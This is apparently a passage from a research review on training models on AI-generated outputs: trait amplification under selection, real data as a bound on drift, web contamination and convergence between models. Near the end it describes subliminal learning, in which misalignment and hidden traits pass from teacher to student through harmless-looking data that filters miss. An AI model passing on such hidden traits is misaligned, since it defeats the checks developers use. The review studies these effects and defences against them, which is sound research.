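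These results suggest why sampled answers could carry a planted trait through many rounds without strengthening it. But the bound gives no guarantee for Roe and colleagues' loops, which contained no human labels. With m = 0, the bound is infinite, and errors of up to δ per round could accumulate. Bliss stayed level for 20 rounds, so the errors in those runs were either very small or tended to cancel.

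Language models don't always meet the condition. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven to eight billion parameters on survey answers that matched the majority view of one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the mix from all one group to all the other. On questions covered in training, the models leaned further toward the larger group than the data did. Faithful training on 70% Democratic answers would produce a model that sides with Democrats about 70% of the time. The exaggeration occurred with supervised finetuning alone and with DPO, and it remained when the team measured the models' full answer probabilities rather than only their top choices. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

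Liu and colleagues trained models on human survey opinions and did not feed the models' answers back into training, so they did not test whether the exaggeration compounds. They found that a second round of supervised finetuning, on balanced data, removed a political lean, whereas DPO on the same data left most of it in place. This may help explain why traits built up under continued DPO but not under continued supervised training.

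### Drift toward the original model's leanings

In iterated learning, a theory from research on how languages evolve, each learner studies examples from the previous learner, infers a rule behind them, and produces new examples for the next. If all the learners start with the same leanings, called a prior, those leanings affect the outcome at every step. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners with a shared prior converges to that prior, whatever examples it began with.

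In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed chains of learners that always adopt the single most probable rule. Such a chain settles on one rule that the prior strongly favours, and less favoured rules disappear. If a selector removes unsuitable rules or examples, the chain settles on a favoured rule among the rules that remain.

This can make a planted trait fade. Suppose the original model shows a trait in 5% of its answers, and this tendency counts as much in training as ten examples. The seeded model shows the trait in 60% of its answers, and every round restarts from the original model. With 30 new answers per round, three quarters of the excess over 5% survives each round on average, and the share falls to about 15% after six rounds. With 1,000 answers per round, 99% of the excess survives each round, and the share is still about 50%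 after 20 rounds. Roe and colleagues' supervised runs roughly fit this pattern, with traits often fading on small datasets and lasting much longer on large ones.

Ren and colleagues describe the amplification of bias as inevitable, but their theorem concerns a bias that the original model already has. Roe and colleagues planted traits that were often nearly absent from the original model. For example, the original Qwen3-4B scored only about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness. The two results can both hold, because the same pull toward the prior would strengthen an existing leaning and weaken a planted one.

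Ren and colleagues tested their account by having language models invent acronyms, with the previous round's acronyms in the prompt as examples. Language models tend to prefer common words. When 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, the share rose to about 94% by the end. When the team allowed only uncommon acronyms as examples, the final share was 25%. These models learned from their prompts, without any change to their weights. In a further test, the team trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on its own answers, which an AI judge had ranked for helpfulness. The answers grew longer over the rounds, but more slowly when the judge's instructions favoured brevity.

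Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory with full retraining. They trained two models with seven billion parameters over ten restarted rounds of 50,000 passages each, and measured how systematically sentence structure followed meaning. When the starting data was ordinary text, the measure rose to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31. When it was artificially regular text, the measure began at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. The similar endpoints fit the idea that the model's biases eventually outweigh the starting data, although ordinary model collapse could also have lowered both results. Discarding the 30% of passages that scored worst on tests of comprehension and consistency kept the measure up, but discarding 30% at random did not.

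Neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out. The theory therefore predicts the direction of drift better than its speed or exact endpoint.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found that a bias the original model already had did grow in a loop without selection. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on biographies from 28 professions and then on biographies it had generated. With restarts, an index of how differently the model recognized the professions of men and women rose from 13.2 to between 17.9 and 18.9 after five rounds, depending on the writing prompt.

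Much of the increase came in the first round and the index fluctuated afterward, which looks more like an early jump than steady compounding. Under continued training, the index reached 19.4 with one prompting method, while with the other it rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5. The jump still shows that a loop can strengthen a bias even if nobody selects for it, as other researchers had reported for political bias in GPT-2.

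### Copying and selecting

Most traits did not grow in the supervised and document runs in Roe and colleagues' study, but this is not evidence against Ferbach and colleagues' theorem because those runs tested copying without selection. To test the theorem, the team would have had to use a selector to pick, say, the luckiest of four answers in every round and train the next model only on those picks.

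The preference pairs in the DPO runs always treated the newer model's answer as chosen and an older model's answer as rejected, whatever the answers contained. No person or reward model compared them. Real users who enjoy some optimism might reject answers once they became absurd, so the trait could level off earlier if DPO used their choices. But users who consistently prefer flattery would push the model in the same direction every round, much as the DPO pairs did.

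Roe and colleagues showed that AI-written training data alone does not make a trait grow over successive rounds. Traits grew reliably only when something pushed the model in the same direction every round and the weights carried the result forward. This counts against the idea that any quirk of a widely used model will grow as its text spreads across the web, though a consistent selector could still amplify the traits it favors.

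The scale of the experiments also limits how far their results apply to commercial models. The models ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters, and most rounds used between a few dozen and a thousand examples, whereas developers may train on millions. The steadier results with more data suggest that traits would persist at that scale rather than fade, but no experiment used a dataset close to that size. In addition, no model trained on the outputs of a separately developed one, and no round mixed in real data.

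## The case that real data keeps the drift bounded

Ferbach and colleagues proved full amplification for a loop without real data, and Roe and colleagues' loops also had none. Developers often include real data in training. Janus-Pro's developers, for example, used one real image for every synthetic one. Real data stays the same from round to round, so it pulls each new model part of the way back to the same distribution, however far the previous model had drifted. How much this helps depends on how strongly selection pushes in the other direction.

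### Real data without selection

Suppose first that nobody selects, that training is perfect, and that a share ρ of each round's data is real. The rest comes from the current model. The next model then produces output x with probability

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \rho\,p_{\text{real}}(x) + (1-\rho)\,p_t(x)$$

The gap between the model and the real data is therefore multiplied by 1 − ρ in every round. If 10% of real pictures are warm but 30% of the model's are, training on half real data cuts the excess from 20 points to 10 in the first round and to 5 in the second. With 10% real data, the excess falls to 18 points, then to about 16, and takes seven rounds to halve. Training errors are bounded too. If each round adds at most δ, the total never exceeds δ/ρ, which has the same form as Taori and Hashimoto's bound for model-written labels.

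Real models can't match their training data exactly, even when they have plenty of it. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that a loop of such models can still be stable if the first model is already close to the best version its design allows and less than a third of the training data is synthetic. That limit is lower if even the best version fits the real data poorly. Developers can reuse the same real examples every round. Ferbach and colleagues later showed that any synthetic share below 100% can be stable if the best version fits the real data closely enough.

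Bertrand and colleagues also retrained several image generators on CIFAR-10 and on 70,000 small portraits. Every generator that trained only on its own outputs got steadily worse. One advanced generator stayed stable on CIFAR-10 even when half of its data was synthetic. On the portraits, the same type of generator was stable only when less than about a third of its data was synthetic. This threshold matches the limit in the theorem, but probably by chance, since the CIFAR-10 runs exceeded that limit and stayed stable.

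### A new stable point

With selection, the synthetic part of the data no longer reproduces the current model. If a share s of the data is curated and the rest is real, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{real}}(x) + s\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

where H is the same factor as before. Even a model that matched the real data perfectly would now move away from it, because H is above 1 for well-liked outputs and below 1 for the others. The real distribution is a stable point only if the selector likes all real examples equally. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model that starts at the real distribution has a higher average e^r in every later round, by at least

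$$s(1-s)^2\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{real}}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Real data thus can't cancel a preference. It can only limit how far the preference carries the model.

Under this update, no output can become rarer than 1 − s times its real frequency, because the real data alone supplies that much. If half of the data is real and 20% of real pictures show people, then at least 10% of the model's pictures will show people, even if selectors never keep a generated picture of a person.

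The limit in the other direction depends on K. Since H never exceeds K, an output that is m times as common as in the real data can be at most (1 − s) + sKm times as common in the next round. If sK is below 1, this growth stops at

$$m = \frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

Ferbach and colleagues state the condition as λ < 1/(K − 1), where λ is the ratio of curated to real data. This means that less than 1/K of the data may be curated. The limit is half if selectors choose between two outputs (K = 2) and a quarter if they choose among four, as Midjourney's users do. With K = 2 and a curated share of one third, m is 2, so no output ever becomes more than twice as common as in the real data. Ferbach and colleagues express this as a limit of log m on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

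Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that when the curated share is below 1/K, the loop has exactly one stable point and approaches it from any starting point, so the model does not keep drifting within its bounds. Their proof also covers selectors whose judgments vary at random around a common reward. Zhang and colleagues found a comparable threshold, which also depends on K, for two models that train on each other's outputs.

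Zhao and colleagues showed that with enough real data, a small change in the rewards moves the stable point only slightly, whereas without real data it can change the outcome completely. Suppose half of all pictures are portraits and half are landscapes. If selectors like both equally, a loop without real data keeps them at 50% each. If the reward for portraits is just 0.01 higher, they eventually take over, in about a thousand rounds when K = 2. When half of the data is real, portraits settle at 50.1% under the same preference.

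None of these results requires the fixed data to come from people. Ferbach and colleagues point out that it can also consist of outputs from the first model in the loop. The later models then stay close to the first one, including in any bias it had.

### Why the 1/K rule is stricter than necessary

The 1/K rule is sufficient for a bound but not necessary, because it assumes an output wins every comparison in every round. Few preferences are that strong. For example, with the warm pictures and K = 2, H is at most 1.46, not 2.

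For very large K, the rule allows almost no curated data, yet the models can still settle. Wei and colleagues derived the stable point for this case, with a selector whose preferences stay the same:

$$p^*(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{real}}(x)\cdot\frac{Z}{Z - s\,e^{r(x)}}$$

Z is the average of e^r at the stable point. The final fraction is always above 1, so no output can fall below 1 − s times its real frequency. The fraction is close to 1 for disliked outputs, which end up near that minimum, and it can be large for the best-liked outputs.

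Wei and colleagues also give a general condition that guarantees convergence for any K, but it is far stricter than the 1/K rule. At the strength of preference in their experiments, it allows about one curated picture in a billion. They describe the constants behind it as worst-case values, and their training loops stayed stable with a curated share of 10%. A developer whose data breaks one of these conditions loses a guarantee, but the preference will not necessarily take over.

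### The warm pictures with real data

The earlier example shows how much real data is enough in one simple case. Warm pictures again have reward 1 and others reward 0, selectors choose between two, and 10% of the real pictures are warm. (These figures are again calculations, not measurements.) Write ρ for the real-data share, with the rest of the data curated, and p for the share of warm pictures. The model stops changing when

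$$\rho\,(p - 0.1) = (1-\rho)\cdot 0.462\,p(1-p)$$

The left side is the pull of the real data in one round, and the right side is the push from selection.

| Real-data share | Warm pictures at the stable point |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10.5% |
| 67% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 79% |
| None | 100% |

Lowering the real-data share raises the warm share much more when little real data is left. Going from 90% to 50% real data adds about 6 points to the warm share, while going from 30% to 10% adds 45.

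The reason is that selection multiplies what the model already produces, while real data adds the same amount every round. As long as warm pictures are rare, each one leads to 1.462 × (1 − ρ) warm pictures in the next version through the curated data. With half real data, this number is 0.73, so warm pictures persist only because the real data keeps supplying more. With 30% real data, it is 1.02, so warm pictures multiply even without that supply, until they are so common that they mostly compete with each other.

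A rare trait stays rare when the real-data share is above about 32%, but it can spread when the share is lower. If one real picture in a million were warm, training on half real data would keep warm pictures to about two in a million of the model's output. With 10% real data, they would climb to 76%.

A larger K or a stronger preference raises the crossover. With the same reward gap of 1, the crossover is 47% real data for K = 4 and 63% for very large K. For an infinitely strong preference, it is 1 − 1/K, which is the 1/K rule.

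The calculation so far assumes that all of the synthetic data is curated. Adding some of the model's own unselected outputs slows the drift but doesn't change the stable point, because these outputs repeat the model's current mix. For example, a dataset with 10% real data, 10% curated outputs and 80% unselected outputs still leads to 16% warm pictures, the same as an even split between real and curated data. The ratio of curated to real data determines the stable point, so a low share of real data is not necessarily a problem.

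### Image experiments with real data

In one small test, Ferbach and colleagues trained a generator on points in eight clusters, with a selector that preferred points near the centre of one of them. Without real data, the generator eventually produced points only in that cluster. With equal amounts of real and curated data, it remained stable but placed more points in the favoured region.

They also repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on classifier confidence, this time with a dataset that was two thirds real data. The ten classes stayed in roughly even proportions. The average reward still rose at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. This was a fairly easy test, however, because the reward was only indirectly related to the classes.

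Wei and colleagues used a harder test, with a selector that strongly preferred airplanes. When 90% of the data was real, the classes stayed close to even for all twenty rounds. The result was similar when the selector initially preferred cats, whereas in the runs without real data the starting preference changed the result. They also proved that enough real data leads to a single stable point even when the selector's preferences drift toward the model's outputs.

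Wei and colleagues also tried lower shares of real data and reported results for four of the less favoured classes: frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each made up 10% of the real data. Their final shares were 10% to 11% each with 80% real data, and 6% to 8% each with 50%. In the 50% case, the formula for very large K and an unchanging preference of this strength predicts about 5% for each of them and 55% for airplanes. The trained models drifted less than that, as they did in the runs without real data. Wei and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

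The composition of the real data mattered as well as the amount. In a further run, Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of the four classes at 8% or more as cheaply as possible, assuming that pictures of them were 25 to 30 times as expensive as pictures of airplanes or cars. The resulting dataset was only a third real data, but almost all of that third was pictures of the four classes. After twenty rounds, each class made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output, at about two thirds of the cost of using 80% ordinary real data. The method works only for traits that the developer has thought to protect, so it would not help with the hidden correlations that make selection for one trait increase another.

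### Replacing old data or adding to it

In all of these loops, each round's synthetic data disappears in the next round. On the web, old pages usually remain when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Each new model then trained from scratch, either on the latest collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

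The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. The larger size of the accumulated dataset explained only part of this difference, because models trained on an equally large amount of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly. The results for models of molecules were similar. For a model that generated faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses tended to disappear.

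In linear regression, the simplest case to analyze, every round adds about the same amount of error if each dataset replaces the last, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

This result helped to calm fears of model collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not select among the outputs. The effect of a selector's preference fades more slowly than those errors. Suppose the warm-picture model's training data starts as one batch of real pictures, and each round adds an equally large curated batch but no new real data. The push in round i is proportional to 1/i rather than 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The warm share rises from 10% to 21% after ten rounds and to 43%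 after a hundred, and in theory it eventually approaches 100%. Replacing the data each round would bring the share to 92% after ten rounds, so accumulation slows amplification enormously but doesn't bound it.

The drift is bounded again if every round also adds new real data in a fixed proportion. The model then reaches the same stable point as in the table above, but takes longer to get there. For a loop that may only run for a few dozen rounds, the delay could matter more than the end point.

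### How little real data is enough

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied this kind of loop, in which new real data and new model outputs both arrive every round and everything accumulates. They proved that the models converge to the true distribution for any positive real-data share α, and that the distance after t rounds is at most proportional to

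$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when the two exponents are equal. Here p describes how fast the same type of model would improve with purely real data. If α is larger than p, the synthetic data doesn't slow learning down in this sense. If α is smaller, it does, and the slowdown can be severe. With α = 0.5 as the smaller exponent, the guaranteed distance halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. With α = 0.1, it halves only when the number of rounds grows about a thousandfold.

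Their experiments were more encouraging than these rates. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds, each on about a million tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia articles and the model's own output. The output lost nearly all its variety without real text, but with 10% real text it stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting articles it hadn't seen. Models that generate handwritten digits also improved steadily as long as some of the data was real. However, each round used new real examples, so the models saw more and more real data over time.

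Wang and colleagues assume that nobody selects among the outputs, so their result doesn't show that 10% real data is enough when someone does. They acknowledge this in their discussion, noting that model outputs are selected, edited and amplified before they reach a training set, which could make the effects of contamination better or worse. In the warm-picture example, 10% real data prevents random errors from taking over but lets a mild preference raise the warm share from 10% to 79%. The results of Bertrand and colleagues and of Gerstgrasser and colleagues have the same limitation, since they concern collapse and not a selector's preference.

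Ferbach and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues studied selection itself, and Wei and Zhang examined real data as a defence against hostile selectors. This evidence indicates that the amount of real data needed depends on how strong the preference is and how many outputs the selector sees, so no single percentage is safe for every loop.

### The real-data share in practice

Measurements of AI-written text on the web give a rough idea of how much of it developers find when they collect new data. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did. In early 2026, the share was about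 9% on .com sites but only about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure because only 10% to 15% of pages contain a publication date, and these pages are not a random sample, according to the method notes from Pew Research Center, which published the study. The detector also counts pages that a person wrote and an AI edited, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Other estimates are higher. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, the marketing firm Graphite found that AI had mainly written 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026.

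The share of AI text in a training set differs from its share on the web because developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, give some sources more weight than others, and add material from elsewhere, such as books and code. If they prefer older or more carefully edited sources, the real-data share will be higher than on the web as a whole. But a survey of web pages would not include the synthetic data that developers add on purpose, such as NVIDIA's summaries of court cases. In the later stages of training, where models learn to answer questions, other models may supply most of the examples, so the real-data share can be very low even if the first stage used mostly human text.

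It is also unclear how much of the AI text on the web is curated, because the detector can't tell whether someone picked an output from several or posted the only one they generated. If they generated only one, K is 1 and selection adds no preference, whereas posting the best of ten versions is strong selection.

Even so, the 35% figure allows a rough calculation. Suppose a model trained on data that was 65% real and 35% curated, and treat the curated part as its own outputs. With K = 2 and the same mild preference as before, the share of warm pictures would settle at 13%, up from 10%. With very large K, it would settle at 21%. Even the strongest preference could not raise it above 42%, because the real data would keep supplying the other kinds of picture. At these levels, web text alone would shift a model noticeably, but no single preference would take over.

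This calculation assumes that the real part of the data stays fixed, which is becoming harder to ensure. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can be certain where any single example came from, so developers can't just filter out the synthetic ones. Many texts also mix human and AI writing, because people now draft and edit with AI. If model habits enter the text that developers treat as real, that text starts to shift in the same direction as the drift. Wang and colleagues proved that a loop whose real data has a constant bias converges to that bias, and that the models can recover only if later real data becomes less biased. Developers could rely on text from before late 2022, which is almost entirely human-written, but it contains nothing about more recent events.

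## The case that training on each other's outputs makes models alike

Models that train on each other's outputs can become alike even if nobody selects among the outputs, because the shared data pulls each model toward the others, whereas real data would pull it back toward a fixed distribution. Suppose two image models train only on unselected outputs, and each exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Model A makes 30% warm pictures and model B makes 10%. If a quarter of each model's data comes from the other model and the rest from itself, A falls to 25% and B rises to 15% in one round. The gap between them halves every round, and both models settle at 20%.

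The average of the two models stays at 20% throughout. Exchange alone brings models closer to their common average, whereas a selector moves that average. If B trains on A's outputs but not the reverse, B moves all the way to 30% and A stays where it was. Most of the documented routes between companies run one way, so a widely copied model could set the level for the others.

### A common pool of outputs

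*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) studies a larger group of developers. Each developer has private real data, and all of them have the same public real data, such as an old copy of the web. In every round, each model adds unselected outputs to a common pool. The developers then retrain on a mixture of the pool and their original data, without adding new real data.

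Two weights describe the mixture. α is the share of each update that comes from the pool, and the remaining 1 − α is real data. β is the share of that real data that is private. If both are 0.5, a developer trains on one quarter private data, one quarter public data and one half pool data. If three developers contribute equally to the pool, the cross-model share of the pool is two thirds.

The theory uses linear regression, where a model is a list of numbers, θ, that determine how strongly each input affects the answer. The formula is simplest when all the datasets cover the same inputs equally well. Developer k's next model is then a weighted average:

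$$\theta_{t+1,k} = (1-\alpha)\left[\beta\,\theta_k^{\text{private}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{public}}\right] + \alpha\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\theta_{t,j} + \text{noise}\right]$$

N is the number of developers, and the noise comes from random variation in the pool. θ_k^private is the model developer k would get from private data alone, and θ^public is the model anyone would get from the public data alone.

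The pool term is the same for every developer, so two models can differ only through their private data. The difference between them is (1 − α)β times the difference between their private datasets, compared with β times without the pool. If the pool supplies half of the data, it halves the gap in the first round, and the gap then stays at that size. Real data keeps the models apart, much as it limits the drift from selection. But the noise is also the same for every developer, so the models come to share their random mistakes.

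Exchange is more useful when the developers know different things. Suppose the true effect of some input is 1, and only developer B's private data contains information about it. B's first model has the correct value, while A's first model sets the effect to 0. Examples involving this input from both models then go into the pool, which supplies half of each update. A has no other evidence, so it adopts the pool's average, 0.5. B averages that 0.5 with the 1 from its private data and gets 0.75.

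B has become worse, but only temporarily. A's value rises to 0.63 in the second round and 0.72 in the third, and by the tenth round A has reached 0.96 and B is back at 0.98. Developer A has gained developer B's private knowledge, although B never shared its private data. If both had trained only on the pool, they would have agreed on 0.5 after one round, and no later round would have corrected the mistake.

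Vu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It requires that all the real data follow the same underlying rule, that the data in each update cover every input, and that the influence of earlier models fade over the rounds. Each model's average estimate then converges to the true value, even if every initial model was wrong about something. This depends on there being a single true value, so the proof gives no reason to expect full agreement on matters of taste, where the private datasets may reflect real differences between people.

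Vu and colleagues simulated four developers whose private datasets each covered only 5 of 15 input dimensions. They compared the resulting models with an ideal model trained on everyone's real data. All four came closest to the ideal when α and β were both 0.5. When α = 1, developers discard their real data, and random errors accumulate as in model collapse.

### Three small language models

To test the theory, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, a language model with 350 million parameters that Meta released in 2022. They chose it because its original training data is public. The first copy's private data was a set of science exam questions, the second's was a set of school mathematics problems, and the third's was a set of grade-school science questions. The public data was a collection of books. In each of 15 rounds, the models completed prompts from their own datasets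 to fill the pool, and the team trained each model on a new mixture of 12,500 examples.

The table shows each model's loss at β = 0.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct text. Each cell lists the losses for the science-exam, mathematics and grade-school science models, in that order.

| Test | Start | No pool data | Half pool data | Only pool data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 3.3 / 5.1 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 5.1 / 3.8 | 3.3 / 3.5 / 3.4 | 3.5 / 3.5 / 3.6 |
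| Mathematics | 3.1 / 1.8 / 2.9 | 3.5 / 1.7 / 2.9 | 1.9 / 1.7 / 1.9 | 2.2 / 2.3 / 2.2 |
| Grade-school science | 3.3 / 3.9 / 2.8 | 3.6 / 4.2 / 2.9 | 3.0 / 3.1 / 2.9 | 3.1 / 3.1 / 3.1 |

When half of the training data came from the pool, every model improved on the other models' tasks and stayed within 0.1 of its starting loss on its own. The mathematics model gained the most on science exams, where its loss fell from 5.1 to 3.5, so it gave correct tokens about five times as much probability on average. The gap in loss between the best and worst models on each test was between 1.1 and 1.8 at the start and 0.2 after 15 rounds.

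Training on pool data alone made the losses even more similar, but each model got worse at the task it had originally done best. Without pool data, the models stayed as far apart as before or moved further apart. So the exchange made the models more similar, and keeping some real data let them benefit from it without losing their original skills.

Models with similar losses can still write different answers, so Vu and colleagues also compared the outputs of two copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. They converted the outputs to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way. On science prompts, the similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the training data came from the pool, but fell to 0.70 when none did. On passages from the public books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with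 the pool and to 0.59 without it. Most of the increase on these passages must have come from training on the same books, so similar outputs don't prove that models trained on each other's outputs.

The benefit is easy to see in these experiments because the test questions have correct answers. Two models that both learn to solve an equation will become more alike. The drawback of this similarity would be clearer for essays, advice or pictures, which the experiments did not cover. Similarity would also matter to anyone who uses a second model to check the first, since two models that learned from the same pool of outputs may make the same mistake.

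The setup probably exaggerates the benefit. The pool held answers to prompts from the same datasets as the tests, whereas most text on the web would be irrelevant to any one task. OPT-350m is also small and old, and had a lot to learn about school mathematics. A current commercial model would have less to gain. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters, but these are small too. In every experiment, the models were copies of one original, so the results don't show how well exchange works between models that different companies built separately.

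### Similarity among deployed models

Commercial models give similar answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models 100 such questions, taken from real conversations with chatbots, and compared 25 of the models in detail. For each pair of models, the average similarity between their answers, again measured with embeddings, was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

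These scores are less striking than they look, because answers that express different ideas also score high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 because both answers addressed the same request in a similar format. This explains only part of the effect, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

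Some ideas were very common in the original data. When asked for a metaphor about time, models compared it to a river in 90% of their answers. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same questions, so the models may have been repeating each other or all repeating people.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people by giving three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different companies. In one test, participants had to think of unusual uses for objects such as a book or a fork. The average distance was 0.46 between two models' answers and 0.74 between two people's answers. People's answers also varied much more than models' on the other tests. When Wenger and Kenett considered only one-word answers, to rule out differences in style, the distances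 were 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people.

It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models that different providers had released at around the same time. On the test of unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the questions from Jiang and colleagues' study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The downward trend appeared in all 1,000 random selections of models.

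Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, reached a different conclusion using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. They followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Embeddings again showed convergence, as the distance between families fell by 10%. But when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by almost 10%. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly, 14 showed families moving apart. Families diverged most in how their models opened and closed answers.

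The two studies are compatible, because models can converge on the same general ideas while their details and manners grow apart. When human raters in Qiu and colleagues' study judged similarity of meaning, they agreed more with the sentence-level measure than with whole-answer embeddings, so the embedding trend is weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears. Each model also became more repetitive. Of the 22 measures of variety within a model that changed significantly, 17 fell. A user who asks one model the same question several times may therefore get less varied answers, even if different models are not becoming interchangeable.

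A third study, *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026), found that newer models were more similar to models from other families than older models were. But 21 of the 32 models it compared were still most similar to a model from their own family, so differences between developers remain.

### Causes other than exchange

None of these comparisons shows that training on each other's outputs made the models similar. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgments by AI models, lists several other likely causes. Many developers train on overlapping collections of web pages, especially from Common Crawl. They use similar architectures, train their models to predict the next token, then fine-tune them with similar methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources or contamination by synthetic data may be responsible, but say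 the causes remain unclear because companies keep training details private. Patel and colleagues likewise could not separate the effects of training on another model's outputs from those of shared data or common techniques.

Much of the similarity between models seems to have existed before AI-written text had circulated for many rounds, which suggests that other causes came first. In Patel and colleagues' earliest group of models, from 2023, the distance between models on the test of unusual uses was already about 0.50, far below the 0.74 that Wenger and Kenett measured between people. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and partly different objects. Training on each other's outputs could explain some of the later decline in distance.

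The models' openings and closings diverged, which also limits how much training on each other's outputs can explain. If such training simply blended the models, these habits should have become more alike too. But later stages of training may hide the blending. Qiu and colleagues compared successive versions of Olmo 3 and another open model, Tülu 3, and found that many distinctive habits appeared during supervised finetuning. A developer's own examples can evidently give a model a recognizable style, whatever it learned from the web.

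Preference training, by contrast, made the two models more alike. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.25 after supervised finetuning to 0.17 after DPO. Selectors who like the same kinds of answers could therefore make models alike even if the models never train on each other's outputs. But Olmo 3's preference data contained answers from several other models, so both causes were present in this case.

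### What a student model learns from its teacher

Experiments can isolate the effect of exchanging outputs by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and changing only the teacher between runs. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), an early systematic study of this kind, found that students picked up properties of their teachers' text that nobody had meant to pass on. The training also changed which answers the students preferred when they acted as judges. Developers use AI judges to select training data, so exchanging outputs can make the judges more alike as well as the models trained on the data they select.

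The same study then tested deliberate selection of the teachers' outputs, which increased the length of the students' answers by up to 116% and the variety of their vocabulary by up to 43%, and reduced toxicity by up to 40%. Properties such as length are visible in the training data, so a developer can measure and correct for them.

Other traits can pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too. In further experiments, misalignment passed from teacher to student through data that looked harmless. A filter for unwanted words would find nothing to remove from such data.

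Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. A plausible reason is that two copies of the same model represent their traits in nearly the same way. Small adjustments that make the student imitate the teacher's numbers would then also move its other habits toward the teacher's. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear, and the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested only simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees.

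Later studies have found the effect in more settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced it in eight new fine-tuning tasks and presented a method to detect and block the hidden traits without harming performance on the task. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a student picks up a teacher's trait, related traits tend to strengthen too. The study grouped cities by region and animals by kind, and a preference for one member of a group often strengthened preferences for other members. A developer who tested the student only for the teacher's favourite could miss part of the change.

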